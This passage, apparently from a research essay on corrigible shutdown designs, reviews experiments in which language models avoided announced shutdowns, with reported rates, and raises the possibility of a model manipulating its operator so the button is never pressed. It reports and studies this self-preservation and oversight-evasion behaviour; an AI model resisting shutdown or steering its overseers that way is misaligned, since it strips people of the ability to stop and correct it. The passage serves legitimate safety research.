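Recent tests of language models mostly measure whether a model stops when told to. Thorstad reports that when Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of math problems, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A prompt telling them to comply cut this to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 percent for Grok 4, and giving shutdown priority over every other instruction brought Grok 4 down to 2 percent. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same environment, traced its resistance to a misguided attempt to finish the task, and found that a clear statement of priorities removed it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded software work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. When the models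 could check a signature on the request, they failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 percent of cases, depending on the type of work. Without that check, the rate on one set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent for Qwen 3.8 27B, and from 0 to 23 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5. Because the experimenters insert the request regardless of how the work is going, this comes close to testing obedience under do(B = 1). An agent built by conditioning, by intervening or by Hudson's method should pass, because all three stop after a press. They differ in what they do beforehand to influence the press, which *ShutdownMod* can't test because the model's earlier steps come from a recording. Biyani and colleagues point out that a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. The models in Schlatter and colleagues' test could act to avoid the shutdown, but the effect of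 clearer wording suggests that many of them were following what they took to be their instructions, so their behavior is little evidence of how they would value a press. To distinguish the three kinds of agent, a test would have to let a model influence when presses come, for example by offering it an easy way to have the button pressed only after failures.
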